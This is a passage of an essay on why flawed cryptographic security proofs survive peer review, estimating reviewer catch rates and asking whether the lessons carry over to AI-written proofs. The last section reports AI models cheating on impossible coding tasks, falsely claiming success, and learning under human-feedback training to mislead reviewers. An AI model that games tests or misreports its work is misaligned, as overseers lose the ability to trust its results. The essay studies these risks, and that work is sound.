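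A reader would have found the error by comparing the inputs the definition allows with those the proof covers. A programmer would naturally test a repeated item, but the case is easy to overlook when the notation M₁, …, Mₖ looks like a list of k different things. Readers of the conference volume could not make the comparison because Bellare and colleagues had left every proof to a longer version on the web.

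The original proof does hold for batches of distinct messages. But Bellare himself, writing later with Nanprempre and Neven about a related kind of signature, argued that such a restriction rules out interesting applications and makes users more likely to make mistakes.

### Bluetooth: a proof about a slightly different protocol

When two Bluetooth devices pair, they first agree on a secret key by exchanging points on an elliptic curve, each with an x and a y coordinate. An intruder between them could replace the points with others. To prevent this, both devices display a six-digit number computed from the exchange, and their owner confirms that the numbers match.

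In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called "a rigorous proof of security" for this procedure. He stressed Bluetooth's popularity and noted that researchers had often found weaknesses in key exchange protocols that had no proofs, sometimes many years after their release. In his model, the devices computed the six-digit number from the complete points, so if an intruder changed the points, the numbers would differ with probability 0.999999. In the actual protocol, the devices used only the x-coordinates, so the owner's check did not cover the y-coordinates. Biham and Neumann published an attack that exploited this difference in 2018. According to Koblitz and Menezes, it worked on all Bluetooth implementations. By then manufacturers were shipping about one Bluetooth product a year for every two people on Earth.

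Lindell had treated the curve as an abstract group, a set whose elements can be combined but have no other features. Cryptographers often make this simplification. An abstract group has no coordinates, so the question of which coordinates the devices use does not arise.

Lindell's theorem may be correct for the protocol he described. The failure was a specification gap, a difference between the statement he proved and the claim people rely on. A referee could have checked every line of his paper without finding it. To find it, a reader would have had to compare the paper's protocol with the Bluetooth specification and notice that the six-digit number depended on different things in each.

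### HMAC: a valid theorem with too strong a reading

HMAC is the most widely used way of building message authentication codes from hash functions. These hash functions process a message block by block with a smaller function, f. In 2006 Bellare proved that NMAC, a close relative of HMAC, is pseudorandom if f is, meaning that nobody without the key can feasibly tell its outputs from random ones. An earlier proof for HMAC had also assumed that it is hard to find two messages with the same hash. Bellare's proof did not need this assumption, which had turned out to be false for some hash functions in use.

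The dispute concerns the practical guarantee that Bellare derived from this theorem. He assumed that the best general attack on f was guessing the key, and concluded that NMAC was secure up to roughly 2^(c/2) / r queries, where c is the hash length in bits and r is the message length in blocks. With messages of up to 2²⁰ blocks, this gives 2⁴⁴ queries for the hash function MD5 and 2⁶⁰ for SHA-1.

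But Bellare's reduction uses a particular pair of messages, chosen to make a certain probability as high as possible. Such a pair must exist, but nobody has a feasible way to find it. Cryptographers call an algorithm non-uniform if it can be given information like this without having to compute it. The reduction is non-uniform, so the attack on f that it produces is too. The theorem therefore guarantees NMAC's security only if f resists non-uniform attacks, some of which do much better than guessing keys.

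When Koblitz and Menezes repeated the calculation with such attackers, the guarantee fell to at most 2^(c/4) / √r queries. For MD5 that is 2²², or about four million, instead of 18 trillion. For SHA-1 it is 2³⁰. Their criticism is that the theorem does not rule out an attack on NMAC with so few queries, whether or not anyone can carry one out. To notice the problem, a reader would have had to ask whether the theorem's assumption and Bellare's estimate of the strength of f concerned the same kind of attacker.

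The exchange that followed was heated, and Bernstein's slides, *The HMAC brawl* (2012), collect some of it. In February 2012, Koblitz and Menezes announced that they had found a "fundamental flaw" in Bellare's proof. Within two weeks, Bellare had contacted them to object strongly to the word "flaw". Lindell wrote that there was no error and that the critics seemed not to know the non-uniform model. Bellare told Koblitz by email that any analysis with concrete numbers is inherently non-uniform, that this had been understood from the start, and that he had no idea anyone unfamiliar with it would read his paper.

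Defenders of the non-uniform model also argue that its theorems are stronger because they cover more powerful attackers. Koblitz and Menezes reply that the theorems also rely on a stronger assumption. A theorem that assumes more and concludes more is different from the original, neither better nor worse, and the stronger assumption may be very hard to test.

Bellare and Lindell are right that the theorem holds, so this was not a proof flaw in the strict sense. But their defense does not justify the figures of 2⁴⁴ and 2⁶⁰, which Bellare reached by combining a non-uniform reduction with an estimate based on ordinary attacks. Other specialists have made the same mistake. Koblitz and Menezes report that Garg and Gupta assumed a certain problem was hard even for non-uniform attackers, but considered only ordinary attacks when choosing parameters for their signature scheme.

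HMAC also had a specification gap. In *Another look at HMAC*, Koblitz and Menezes (2013) observed that the standards and the research literature treat key length inconsistently, and proved that the version in Bellare's 2006 paper and the standardized version are not interchangeable.

### Errors at the joints

In each of the five cases, a substantial part of the work was correct, and the error lay in its connection to something else.

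| Case | Sound part | Connection that failed | What a reader had to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCB2 | Lemma about XEX* | OCB2 does not always meet the lemma's conditions | The lemma's rules and every use of the component |
| OAEP | Two proofs about plaintext awareness | The proofs used different definitions | Definitions in two papers |
| RSA screening | Proof for distinct messages | The definition also allows repeats | The definition and the proof's cases |
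| Bluetooth | Proof for the modeled protocol | The real protocol checks less | The paper and the Bluetooth specification |
| HMAC | Theorem about NMAC | The practical estimate considered weaker attackers | The theorem's assumption and known attacks on f |

A referee who checked the sound parts one at a time would have approved all of them, and so would a team that divided up a long proof, unless someone was responsible for checking how the parts fit together. The conditions that mattered were easy to overlook. Rogaway stated his two rules with the lemma but did not check them again for decryption, where OCB2 also had to obey them. The condition that the messages be distinct appeared nowhere. If authors repeated a lemma's conditions wherever they used it and explained why they held, a reader would at least have something to check.

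Familiar terms can also hide a failed connection, as "plaintext aware" did. In 2009 Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz found discrepancies in the standard definition of security against chosen-ciphertext attack, which cryptographers had considered settled. Researchers who use the same name for a property may not notice that they are proving different things.

The flaws in the Boneh–Franklin and HMQV proofs fit the pattern, since in both cases one part of the argument relied on something that another part did not provide. But the GCM proofs failed because a lemma was false, and anyone who checked that lemma carefully enough could have found the error. The five cases are also famous, and critics and teachers retell them partly because the mistakes are easy to explain. They show that mismatches between parts of a proof can survive for years, but not what share of all errors are of this kind.

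### Why so few readers noticed

Koblitz and Menezes blame the culture of the field. Besides short deadlines, unread appendices and the lack of credit for reviewing, they point to the pressure on academics to publish a lot, both to build their own reputations and to help their students find jobs. Shai Halevi, another cryptographer, also thought some of the causes were social, and mentioned the habit of publishing at conferences instead of in journals.

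Haste can't explain why the error in OCB2's proof went unnoticed for 14 years, though it may explain why the original referees missed it. Minematsu lists six outside analyses of the OCB family from 2002 to 2017. The researchers looked for attacks that matched the proven limits, studied what happens when users repeat a nonce, or tried to improve the theorems. These were different questions from whether the original proof was right. Two of the researchers, Aoki and Yasuda, knew the design well enough to publish a security proof in 2013 that they took to cover all versions of OCB, but the 2018 discovery invalidated it for OCB2.

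Missing or unread proofs better explain the error in RSA screening, since the conference version contained no proofs. Koblitz and Menezes give a similar example, a batch test for another type of signature. Its designers assured readers that the earlier techniques would prove it sound and added, "Details omitted due to page limits." Boyd and Pavlovski later broke the test, which did not check that the signatures had the required form. Page limits had less to do with the OAEP error, since the unproved implication was in the paper itself. A referee with unlimited time and every appendix could still have missed the Bluetooth error without reading the specification.

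The lack of credit for checking probably matters most after publication, when no editor is asking anyone to read the proof. Inoue and Minematsu got credit for their discovery, which led to a paper at Crypto 2019. But anyone who spends a month on an old proof risks having nothing to publish, and that risk seems greater when the proof is more respected.

Trust in eminent authors is a plausible explanation, but the evidence is indirect. Bellare was an author in three of the five cases and Rogaway in two. This does not show that referees were lenient because of who the authors were, since people who write many important proofs will also write many of the important flawed ones. There is better evidence that researchers trusted the proofs themselves. Shoup attributed OAEP's popularity partly to the widespread belief that somebody had proved it secure. Inoue and Minematsu kept trying to repair OCB2's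 proof because they were convinced that the design was sound. After the OAEP episode, Stern, Pointcheval and two colleagues wrote that people had "somehow overlooked" that proofs need time for public discussion to validate them.

Bellare and Rogaway put more of the blame on the proofs. In a 2006 paper, they called many of them essentially unverifiable and warned that the field might be approaching "a crisis of rigor". Complexity was not the main obstacle in the five cases, although long, complicated proofs do exhaust their readers. The decisive step for OCB2 took up a sentence, and the missing condition for RSA screening would have taken a few words. Shorter proofs would be easier to check, but they can leave out a condition just as easily.

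Specialists also learn from one another which simplifications are acceptable, so they may all fail to question the same one. Lindell's abstract group is an example. Koblitz and Menezes had warned before his paper that assumptions which ignore a group's structure are risky, but such assumptions were so common that a referee would have had little reason to object. SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, is a similar case. In 2002 Bellare and others published a proof that its use of encryption was secure. Their model left out SSH's encryption of the field giving a message's length, and in 2009 Albrecht, Paterson and Watson showed that encrypting this field made an attack possible.

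When several reviewers miss an error for the same reason, adding more reviewers with the same training does little to help catch it. For Bluetooth, an engineer who had implemented the protocol might have been more useful than a third cryptographer, because the engineer would have known which coordinates went into the calculation.

### The dispute over "provable security"

The critics' account has met strong resistance. Oded Goldreich credits rigorous proofs with turning cryptography "from an art to a science", as do Jonathan Katz and Lindell in a textbook. On this view, a design without a proof is supported only by a record of failed attacks and by intuition, which has often misled designers. Katz also objected to judging the field's proofs by the standards of pure mathematics, which he called "snobbery at its purest". Koblitz and Menezes quote this remark with approval and agree that proofs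 should not be rejected on such grounds. The two sides still disagree about how much confidence a proof deserves and whether it is honest to call it a "proof" when speaking to outsiders.

The record of corrections also supports the defense. Cryptographers found all five problems themselves and published them in the field's journals, conferences and archives, usually with a repair. Shoup proposed OAEP+, Fujisaki and colleagues gave a new proof for the RSA version of OAEP, and Minematsu showed how to fix OCB2 with a small change. The field also let its critics speak. In the year of the HMAC quarrel, Menezes (2012) presented *Another Look at Provable Security* at Eurocrypt, one of the conferences that had published flawed proofs.

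The critics have made mistakes too. Koblitz and Menezes knew more than almost anyone about how such proofs fail, yet they claimed an incorrect security bound for NMAC while writing about someone else's mistake. Pietrzak (2013) showed in *A Closer Look at HMAC* that the true bound is weaker by a factor of q, the number of queries the attacker makes, and gave a matching attack to show that it can't be improved.

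The proof also helped expose the weakness in OCB2. Rogaway had stated the conditions his component needed, so Inoue and Minematsu could see that the scheme violated one of them. They had not set out to break OCB2, and Minematsu describes how a small flaw in the proof led them to surprisingly powerful attacks. A precise claim is easier to refute than a vague assurance, which is a good reason to demand proofs even though some will be wrong.

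Self-correction is less comforting for someone who has to decide now whether to use a system. OCB2 had been an ISO standard for nine years when the correction came, and Bluetooth's pairing method was in billions of devices. Researchers found these errors because they happened to be studying an old proof or examining a protocol, not through any organized check. They could as easily have found them ten years earlier or later. Minematsu concluded from OCB2 that the quality of proofs is important and that active verification by third parties is even more important.

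## How likely are expert reviewers to catch an error that is there?

Every flawed proof described so far got past its reviewers. Reviewers also catch flawed proofs, but outsiders seldom hear about them, because committees keep reviews confidential and authors quietly correct or withdraw the paper. The catch rate depends on both the errors reviewers catch and the ones they miss, so nobody can calculate it from the misses alone.

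### Why a list of failures is not enough

The error rate among published proofs is not enough to work out how often reviewers catch errors. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 11% of a field's published proofs are wrong and that reviewers raise no false alarms. By the earlier formula for the residual error rate, this could happen if 20% of submissions were wrong and reviewers caught half of them, or if 12% were wrong and reviewers caught only 8% of those. The published proofs would look equally reliable in both cases, even though review would do a lot of good in the first and almost none in the second.

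The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the chance that a paper is wrong divided by the chance that it is right. With r for the residual error rate and, as before, b for the base rate, c for the catch rate and a for the share of sound papers lost to false alarms, it becomes

r / (1 − r) = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − c) / (1 − a)].

Passing review multiplies the odds that a proof contains an error by (1 − c) / (1 − a), where c is the chance that reviewers catch an error that is there and a is the rate of false alarms. Calculating c requires a and the odds before and after review. Koblitz and Menezes's list provides none of these, because they compiled it to show that failures happen and had no reason to count the sound proofs or the flawed ones that referees rejected.

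Committees also reject many papers for lack of novelty. If they reject sound and flawed papers at the same rate for this reason, the odds that an accepted paper is flawed don't change. But a false theorem can be stronger than any true one, so a committee that looks for striking results may unintentionally favor flawed papers.

### Experiments with planted errors

Medical journals have measured the catch rate by putting errors into a manuscript and counting how many the reviewers report. In controlled trials, reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of work on automated research. Fiona Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. In their results, 221 reviewers found two of the eight on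 average, and 16% found none. Reviewers did not find more weaknesses when they didn't know who wrote the paper or when they had to sign their reports.

Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) ran a larger trial with reviewers for the *BMJ*. They put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* explains that these were published reports of randomized trials with the authors' names removed. The journal invited 607 reviewers, and between 418 and 522 of them read each paper. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, reports that the reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, or 29% to 33%.

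In another trial from 1998, William Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers a fictitious manuscript whose results did not support its conclusions. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* reports that 68% of the reviewers failed to notice this, the most important error in the manuscript.

Reviewers evidently differed widely around these averages, with some finding many errors and others hardly any. With an independent 25% chance of finding each weakness, about 10% of Godlee's reviewers would have found none (0.75⁸), but 16% found none. For the *BMJ* paper with the average of 2.58, the standard deviation was 1.9, while independent chances would have given about 1.4. This variation fits the earlier evidence from Nandi's discoveries that a lot depends on who reads a proof.

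A manuscript with nine errors is also much easier to catch than a manuscript with one. A reviewer with an independent 29% chance of finding each error would find at least one of the nine about 95% of the time, and one might be enough to reject the paper. Many of the flawed security proofs failed at a single step, so the relevant figure for them is the chance of finding one particular error, which was between a quarter and a third in these trials.

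Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* describes a study in which reviewers did no better with natural deficiencies in reports of randomized trials, identifying only a fifth of them. These deficiencies are often omissions, such as how patients were assigned to groups, and a reader has to know what should be there to notice that it is missing.

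Training reviewers has not helped much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomized trials of training, mentoring or feedback, with 616 reviewers in total, and found no effect on the quality of their reports. The results varied so much between trials that a modest benefit remains possible. In the one trial that recorded time spent, reviewers took a little under two hours per manuscript, with or without training.

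Two hours is not enough to check a difficult proof. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* that checking a dense proof line by line can take a reviewer days, and that referees rarely check all the proofs in a submission to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Even a skilled cryptographer will miss an error in a paper's appendix if they read only the main body.

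A medical reviewer cannot rerun the trial and has to judge from an incomplete report. A complete proof, however, contains everything a reader needs to check it, so a determined referee could in principle catch every false step. No comparable experiment with human referees seems to exist for security proofs, or for computer science in general, so it is unclear how much this advantage helps referees catch errors in practice.

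### When mathematicians disagree about a proof

Experiments like these require researchers to know which parts of a manuscript are wrong, but experts don't always agree on that, even for short proofs. Matthew Inglis, Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. They disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians accepted the argument more often than pure mathematicians did. When the researchers showed those who had accepted it an objection other mathematicians had raised, most did not change their minds.

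The study doesn't give a catch rate, because the participants did not share a standard for calling the argument wrong. But it does show that an expert may understand the objection to a doubtful step and still consider the step acceptable. More careful reading would not change that judgment. The dispute over HMAC was partly like this, since Bellare and his critics agreed on what the proof did but not on whether to call it flawed.

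An attack that contradicts the theorem, or an input for which a claimed step fails, is better evidence of a flaw in a security proof than a reviewer's opinion, and such evidence is often available. When nobody has found either, reviewers can disagree over whether a gap is an error or a detail that any competent reader could fill in, so any count of errors depends on where the counter draws that line.

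### Collections that somebody re-examined

A few researchers have checked every work in a set and reported how many contained errors. Because they also counted the sound works, their results give an error rate, but none of the sets is a random sample of refereed security proofs.

The most relevant set of proofs comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) search for encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Many of the candidates relied on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Bernstein (2019), in *Comparing proofs of security for lattice-based encryption*, compared the proofs for 36 versions of such systems from nine submissions. In slides for the paper, he reported some quick checks that he called a "tiny part of full verification". He found faults in four of the nine submissions (44%). Frodo, Round5 and Saber claimed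 theorems that nobody had proved, and a theorem for NewHope had the wrong hypotheses.

Bernstein did only partial checks, so the real number may be higher. But an unproved theorem can still be true, and he did not show that any of the four systems was insecure. He had also codesigned NTRU Prime, one of the five submissions in which he reported no such error. The submissions were entries in a competition, not refereed papers, so the 44% is probably better evidence of how often proofs contain errors before review than of how often errors remain after it. The figure is also very imprecise because it covers only nine submissions. If they were a random sample from a larger group, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from 14% to 79%.

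Some of these problems had come up earlier. In an *OFFICIAL COMMENT* (2018) to NIST, Bernstein wrote that at least two of the theorems in the Frodo submission did not support its security. Another case came up in *New "latticeproofs" survey paper* (2019), a NIST mailing-list thread about his 2019 paper. The designers of LEDAcrypt, which uses error-correcting codes instead of lattices, had applied a known theorem about how often decryption fails, but they defined the failure probability differently from the theorem and did not comment on the difference. This resembles the confusion over "plaintext aware" in the proof for OAEP.

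Mathematics offers a larger set of refereed papers. George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, reviewed 84 published papers for *Mathematical Reviews*, which summarizes the literature. Unlike most of its reviewers, he read the papers carefully. Lamport (2022), in *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, went through Bergman's reviews and judged that 28 of them, a third, reported a serious error in a proof or result. Eleven of those 28 papers contained a false result, and the other 17 had faulty proofs of results that may still be true.

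An error rate of one-third among published papers would be hard to reconcile with effective refereeing. Ignoring false alarms, the odds formula implies that if referees had caught half of the errors, half of the submissions would have to have been wrong to produce that rate. If they had caught 90% of the errors, the share of wrong submissions would have to have been 83%, which is hard to believe of professional algebraists.

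But Bergman's papers all concerned one area, ring theory, and were not a random sample. Two of the false results also relied on other papers in the set that Bergman had found to be wrong, so some of the errors were related. Lamport acknowledges that deciding which errors were serious was subjective. He is reassured that he classified the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and counted 17 errors both times. However, he could not decide about one review and counted it as error-free to match his earlier total, which weakens this support. He had also misquoted his own figure for years, telling audiences that about a third of published papers contained incorrect theorems. *Errors in Proofs* (2019) corrects this to incorrect proofs or theorems.

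More prestigious work seems to hold up better. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) translates the main theorems of 50 papers from that journal into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. In seven of the papers (14%), the published theorem was false as stated because it lacked an assumption. Most of the omissions were trivial. For example, one theorem about random structures gave a bound containing the logarithm of a size. The bound fails when the size is 1, because the logarithm is then zero, so the theorem should have required a size of at least 2.

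Specialists reading these papers would probably have supplied the missing assumptions without noticing. By October 2026, outside groups had submitted machine-checked proofs of the corrected versions of 40 of the 50 theorems, so at least those 40 are true, and the other ten may be too. Browning and colleagues started with the papers whose theorems were easiest to translate, and mistakes may also be easiest to avoid in those papers.

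Their own translations also show how much expert review can miss. They spent ten months writing the translations by hand, then reviewed each one in depth, checking for missing hypotheses and odd special cases. A later audit by AI systems found that they had introduced mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. At least 22% of the translations were therefore still wrong after careful human review, even though the statements are far shorter than a proof.

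The largest count comes from machine learning. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used an AI checker to examine 2,500 randomly chosen papers from two leading conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and the journal TMLR. The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Most were minor, such as a typo in a formula or a wrong cross-reference. The checker flagged a potentially substantive mistake in 36.0% of the papers from TMLR, 30.8% of those from NeurIPS and 23.8% of those from ICLR.

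The researchers examined 316 of the mistakes the checker reported and confirmed 263 (83%). They also planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If both figures applied throughout, the true average would be 4.66 × 0.83 / 0.60, or about 6.5 mistakes per paper. The count of substantive mistakes is less certain because it depends on a judgment of importance. Among the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker marked 76 as substantive and the human reviewers marked 86, but they agreed on only 62. The definition also covers anything that might confuse a typical reader, such as a misstated dataset size, so these figures can't be compared with a share of false theorems.

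| Source | Works | Share with an error | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | 9 submissions for lattice-based encryption | 44% | Unproved theorem or wrong hypotheses |
| Lamport | 84 papers in ring theory | 33% | Serious error in a proof or result |
| Browning and colleagues | 50 papers in the *Annals of Mathematics* | 14% | Missing assumption that makes the theorem false |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 2,500 machine learning papers | 24% to 36%, depending on the venue | Mistake that an AI checker considered potentially substantive |

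Averaging these percentages would be meaningless because each counts something different. But in each of the four sets, a careful second look found errors in at least one work in seven, and three of the sets consisted of papers that had passed peer review.

### A rough comparison before and after review

Estimating the catch rate from the odds formula also requires the share of papers that were wrong before review. Google offered its checking tool to authors before they submitted papers to STOC and to ICML, a machine learning conference. Jayaram and colleagues surveyed the authors afterwards. At STOC, 11.6% of 124 respondents said the tool had found a significant error in their theoretical results, one that took more than an hour to fix. At ICML, 35.4% of 733 respondents said so.

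These figures are rough estimates of the base rate. They would be too low if the tool missed errors, and too high if authors with something striking to report were more likely to respond. The tool examined more than 4,700 submissions across the two conferences, over five times the number of responses.

Machine learning now has figures from both before and after review. Before review, the odds of an error were 0.354 / 0.646, or 0.55, in the ICML survey. After review, they were 0.308 / 0.692, or 0.45, in the NeurIPS papers that Bianchi and colleagues examined. Ignoring false alarms, 1 − c is 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.81, so the catch rate c is about 19%. Using the lower share for ICLR instead would give a catch rate of 43%, and using the share for TMLR would give one slightly below zero.

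A negative catch rate is impossible, so the two sets of figures are poorly matched. The ICML authors reported only errors in theory, while Bianchi and colleagues also counted mistakes in tables and text. The venues, years and AI tools differed too. The comparison can't establish that machine learning referees catch only a fifth of errors, but it also provides no evidence that they catch most.

### Why known errors are a poor guide

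Counting the errors that have already come to light in a field would greatly underestimate how many there are. *The error rate of algorithm analyses* (Bernstein 2025) reports a 2013 count in which well under 1% of mathematics papers in almost every area had a published erratum. Bergman, however, found serious errors in a third of the papers he reviewed. If that rate were typical, fewer than one in thirty papers with serious errors would ever get a published correction.

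The undercount is worst for recent work. Suppose that half of all flaws in security proofs surface within 7.5 years, the median lag in the earlier table, and that each undiscovered flaw has the same chance of surfacing every year. Only about 17% of the flaws in two-year-old proofs would have surfaced, leaving about five undiscovered flaws for each known one. Among fifteen-year-old proofs, 75% would have surfaced. These assumptions are probably optimistic, since the true median lag may be longer.

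Widely used systems also get more scrutiny, which distorts comparisons because an obscure proof may have no known flaw only because nobody has looked for one. Suppose 20 of 100 famous proofs and 20 of 100 obscure ones are flawed. If researchers reread the famous proofs and find 15 of the flawed ones, but come across only one flawed obscure proof, the famous proofs will appear fifteen times less reliable even though the two groups are equally bad.

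A single multiplier can't correct these two biases, because scrutiny and time interact. OCB2 was famous, and researchers studied it for 14 years before anyone noticed its error. A little-known scheme from the same year may not yet have had a careful reader.

Applying the same check to every work in a set avoids both biases. Bianchi and colleagues ran one checker over papers from different years and found more mistakes in the newer ones. The NeurIPS average rose from 3.8 per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. A list of publicly known errors would probably have shown more mistakes in the older papers. Longer appendices might explain part of the rise, but the researchers also found an increase when they checked only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper.

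Bernstein has proposed a similar approach for cryptography, with a stricter test. He argues that existing evidence can't rule out that fewer than 1% of papers with proofs contain an error, or that more than 50% do. He would draw 100 papers at random from those posted to the Cryptology ePrint Archive in 2024 that analyze the cost of attacks. For each, he would either produce a machine-checked proof, written in a formal language so that a program can verify every step, or find a counterexample to something the paper claims to have proved. Another careful reading would not be enough, since the new reader might repeat the author's mistake.

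The first paper Bernstein drew contained an error. It gave a finite formula for an algorithm's average running time, and within a day he found an input on which the algorithm runs forever. If fewer than 1% of such papers were wrong, the chance of drawing a wrong one first would have been below 1%. But these are preprints, many of which no referee had seen, and he counts a whole paper as wrong if it contains one false claim, even one the authors could easily fix.

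### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Software engineers face the same problem when several people inspect a program or its design and want to know how many defects remain. In 1992 Stephen Eick and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories borrowed a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations. Biologists catch, mark and release some fish, then check what share of a later catch is marked. Eick and his colleagues used the overlap between reviewers' lists of defects in the same way.

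Suppose that one reviewer finds 12 errors in a long document and another, working independently, finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The other reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, so that person's catch rate appears to be 50%, and their 10 errors should be about half of the total. In general, if the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ errors and have m in common, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

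Here the estimated number of errors, N, is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the reviewers found 16 different errors, so about four remain. The method is useful because it estimates the catch rate without anyone knowing the true number of errors.

The formula that estimates the total number of errors from the overlap between two reviewers' findings works only if the errors one reviewer finds are no more or less likely than the rest to be found by the other. This assumption fails when some errors are easier to find than others. For example, a document might have 20 easy errors that each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones that each reviewer has a 10% chance of finding. Each reviewer will find about 20 errors, 18 easy and 2 hard. They will have about 16.4 in common, nearly all easy, so the formula gives a total of about 24 instead of 40. The reviewers will conclude that together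 they missed about one error, when they missed about 16.

The estimate is also too low if the reviewers talk to each other before they finish their lists, or if they have learned the same habits. It is too high if they divide up the work, because they are then unlikely to find the same errors. False alarms tend to raise it as well, since two reviewers are unlikely to invent the same mistake. When only one or two errors appear on both lists, one more or one fewer can halve or double the estimate.

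The overlap between reviewers' lists cannot reveal errors that no reviewer can detect. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. Together, the reviewers found 93. The other seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake, and he knew of them only because he had planted them. Human reviewers of security proofs seem to have a similar weakness. The proofs for RSA screening and OCB3 each lacked a condition that the theorem needed, and the proof for OAEP lacked an entire step.

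Two reviewers' lists of errors in a single security proof will usually be too short to compare, because the proof may contain only one serious flaw. The method could still work across many papers. A conference that receives three reports on each submission could count the flaws that one, two or all three reviewers found before they discussed the paper. IACR's conferences receive thousands of reports a year, so the data exist, but no such count seems to have been published. The result would usually be an upper limit on the catch rate, because easy errors and shared blind spots both make reviewers look better than they are.

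### A range for security proofs

The evidence suggests that one expert reviewer has roughly a 20% to 35% chance of catching a particular serious error. The lower figure comes from naturally occurring deficiencies in medical papers and the upper one from planted errors. If a committee assigns three reviewers to a paper, a reasonable range for the chance that at least one catches the error is 20% to 70%. It would be near 20% if each reviewer had a 20% chance and all three tended to miss the same errors, and near 70% if each had a one-third chance and they missed errors independently (1 − (2/3)³ = 0.70).

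If 12% of submissions were wrong, as the STOC survey might suggest, and reviewers' catch rate were in this range, 4% to 10% of accepted papers would be wrong. Using the 35% from ICML instead of 12%, 14% to 30% of accepted papers would be wrong. These calculations again ignore false alarms and assume that committees choose among the remaining papers without regard to correctness.

The support for this range is weak because the rate was measured on medical reviewers, whose task and training differ from those of cryptographers. Specialists who worked through every line of a proof might catch well over 70% of errors. Reviewers would catch no errors in an appendix that none of them opened, and almost none like Bluetooth's if they all accepted the same simplification. The range is best read as an estimate for flaws in the parts of a proof that reviewers read, and a direct experiment could easily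 overturn even that estimate.

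## Do the lessons of human-written proofs apply to technical work written by AI?

The estimate that a reviewer has a 20% to 35% chance of catching a particular serious error comes from experts reading work by other people. It carries over to AI work only if AI systems make similar mistakes and experts can follow their arguments about as well. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, give four main reasons to expect that reviewers will do worse:

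- Training rewards work that looks right to human judges, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones that the judges miss.
- AI systems may make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers may not know to look for them.
- Some arguments may be too hard for any human to evaluate.
- Copies of one model share their training and their weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so they may repeat the same mistake across many pieces of work.

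Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute fear that AI agents doing this research could produce convincing but badly mistaken evidence that the next AI system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

Their argument applies less directly to proofs. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may differ. They worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, and their example of a crisp task is proving a mathematical result. But the error in OCB2's proof went unnoticed for 14 years, so experts can be unreliable on crisp tasks too. Security work also involves the fuzzy task of deciding what a theorem means for the system's users.

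### Mistakes that survive training

Training could concentrate a model's mistakes where reviewers miss them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model writes 100 proofs, of which 10 contain an obvious error and another 10 a subtle one. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so they catch half of the errors overall and 10 wrong proofs get through. The developers then train the model to avoid the errors that the reviewers caught. If this removes nine of the obvious errors and one of the subtle ones, 10 wrong proofs remain, nine of them subtle. At the same rates, the reviewers now catch only 18% of the errors, and about eight wrong proofs get through.

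In this example, training halved the number of errors but reduced the number that got past review by less than a fifth. Anyone who assumed that reviewers still caught half of the errors would be far too confident. The reviewed work would still be slightly more reliable than before. It would become less reliable only if training not only removed errors that look wrong but also produced new ones that look right.

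*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training a model on human feedback made it more convincing but no better at the tasks. After the training, people working under a time limit approved its wrong answers more often, by 24% on questions about a long text and by 18% on programming problems. The reviewers were not specialists reading proofs, and the models were much weaker than those of 2026.

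Bowkis and colleagues also cite tests of two newer models on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Human authors also learn what referees will accept, so the difference between them and AI systems is one of degree.

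Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, described a similar impression of his own field in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026). He wrote that models can produce real results but are "much better at producing results that look real but are misleading". He did not count the misleading ones, but his remark suggests that experts see many more wrong results than are published.

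The idea that AI mistakes will be unlike human ones has less support. Bowkis and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. For proofs, the idea is still a conjecture, and no experiment seems to have compared how often specialists catch human and AI errors of equal importance.

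Unfamiliar mistakes might be easier to catch. Cryptographers were unlikely to object to the simplification in Lindell's Bluetooth proof because they often made it themselves. Reviewers don't share an AI system's habits in this way, so a strange step in its work could stand out.

### Two AI proofs of one cryptography problem

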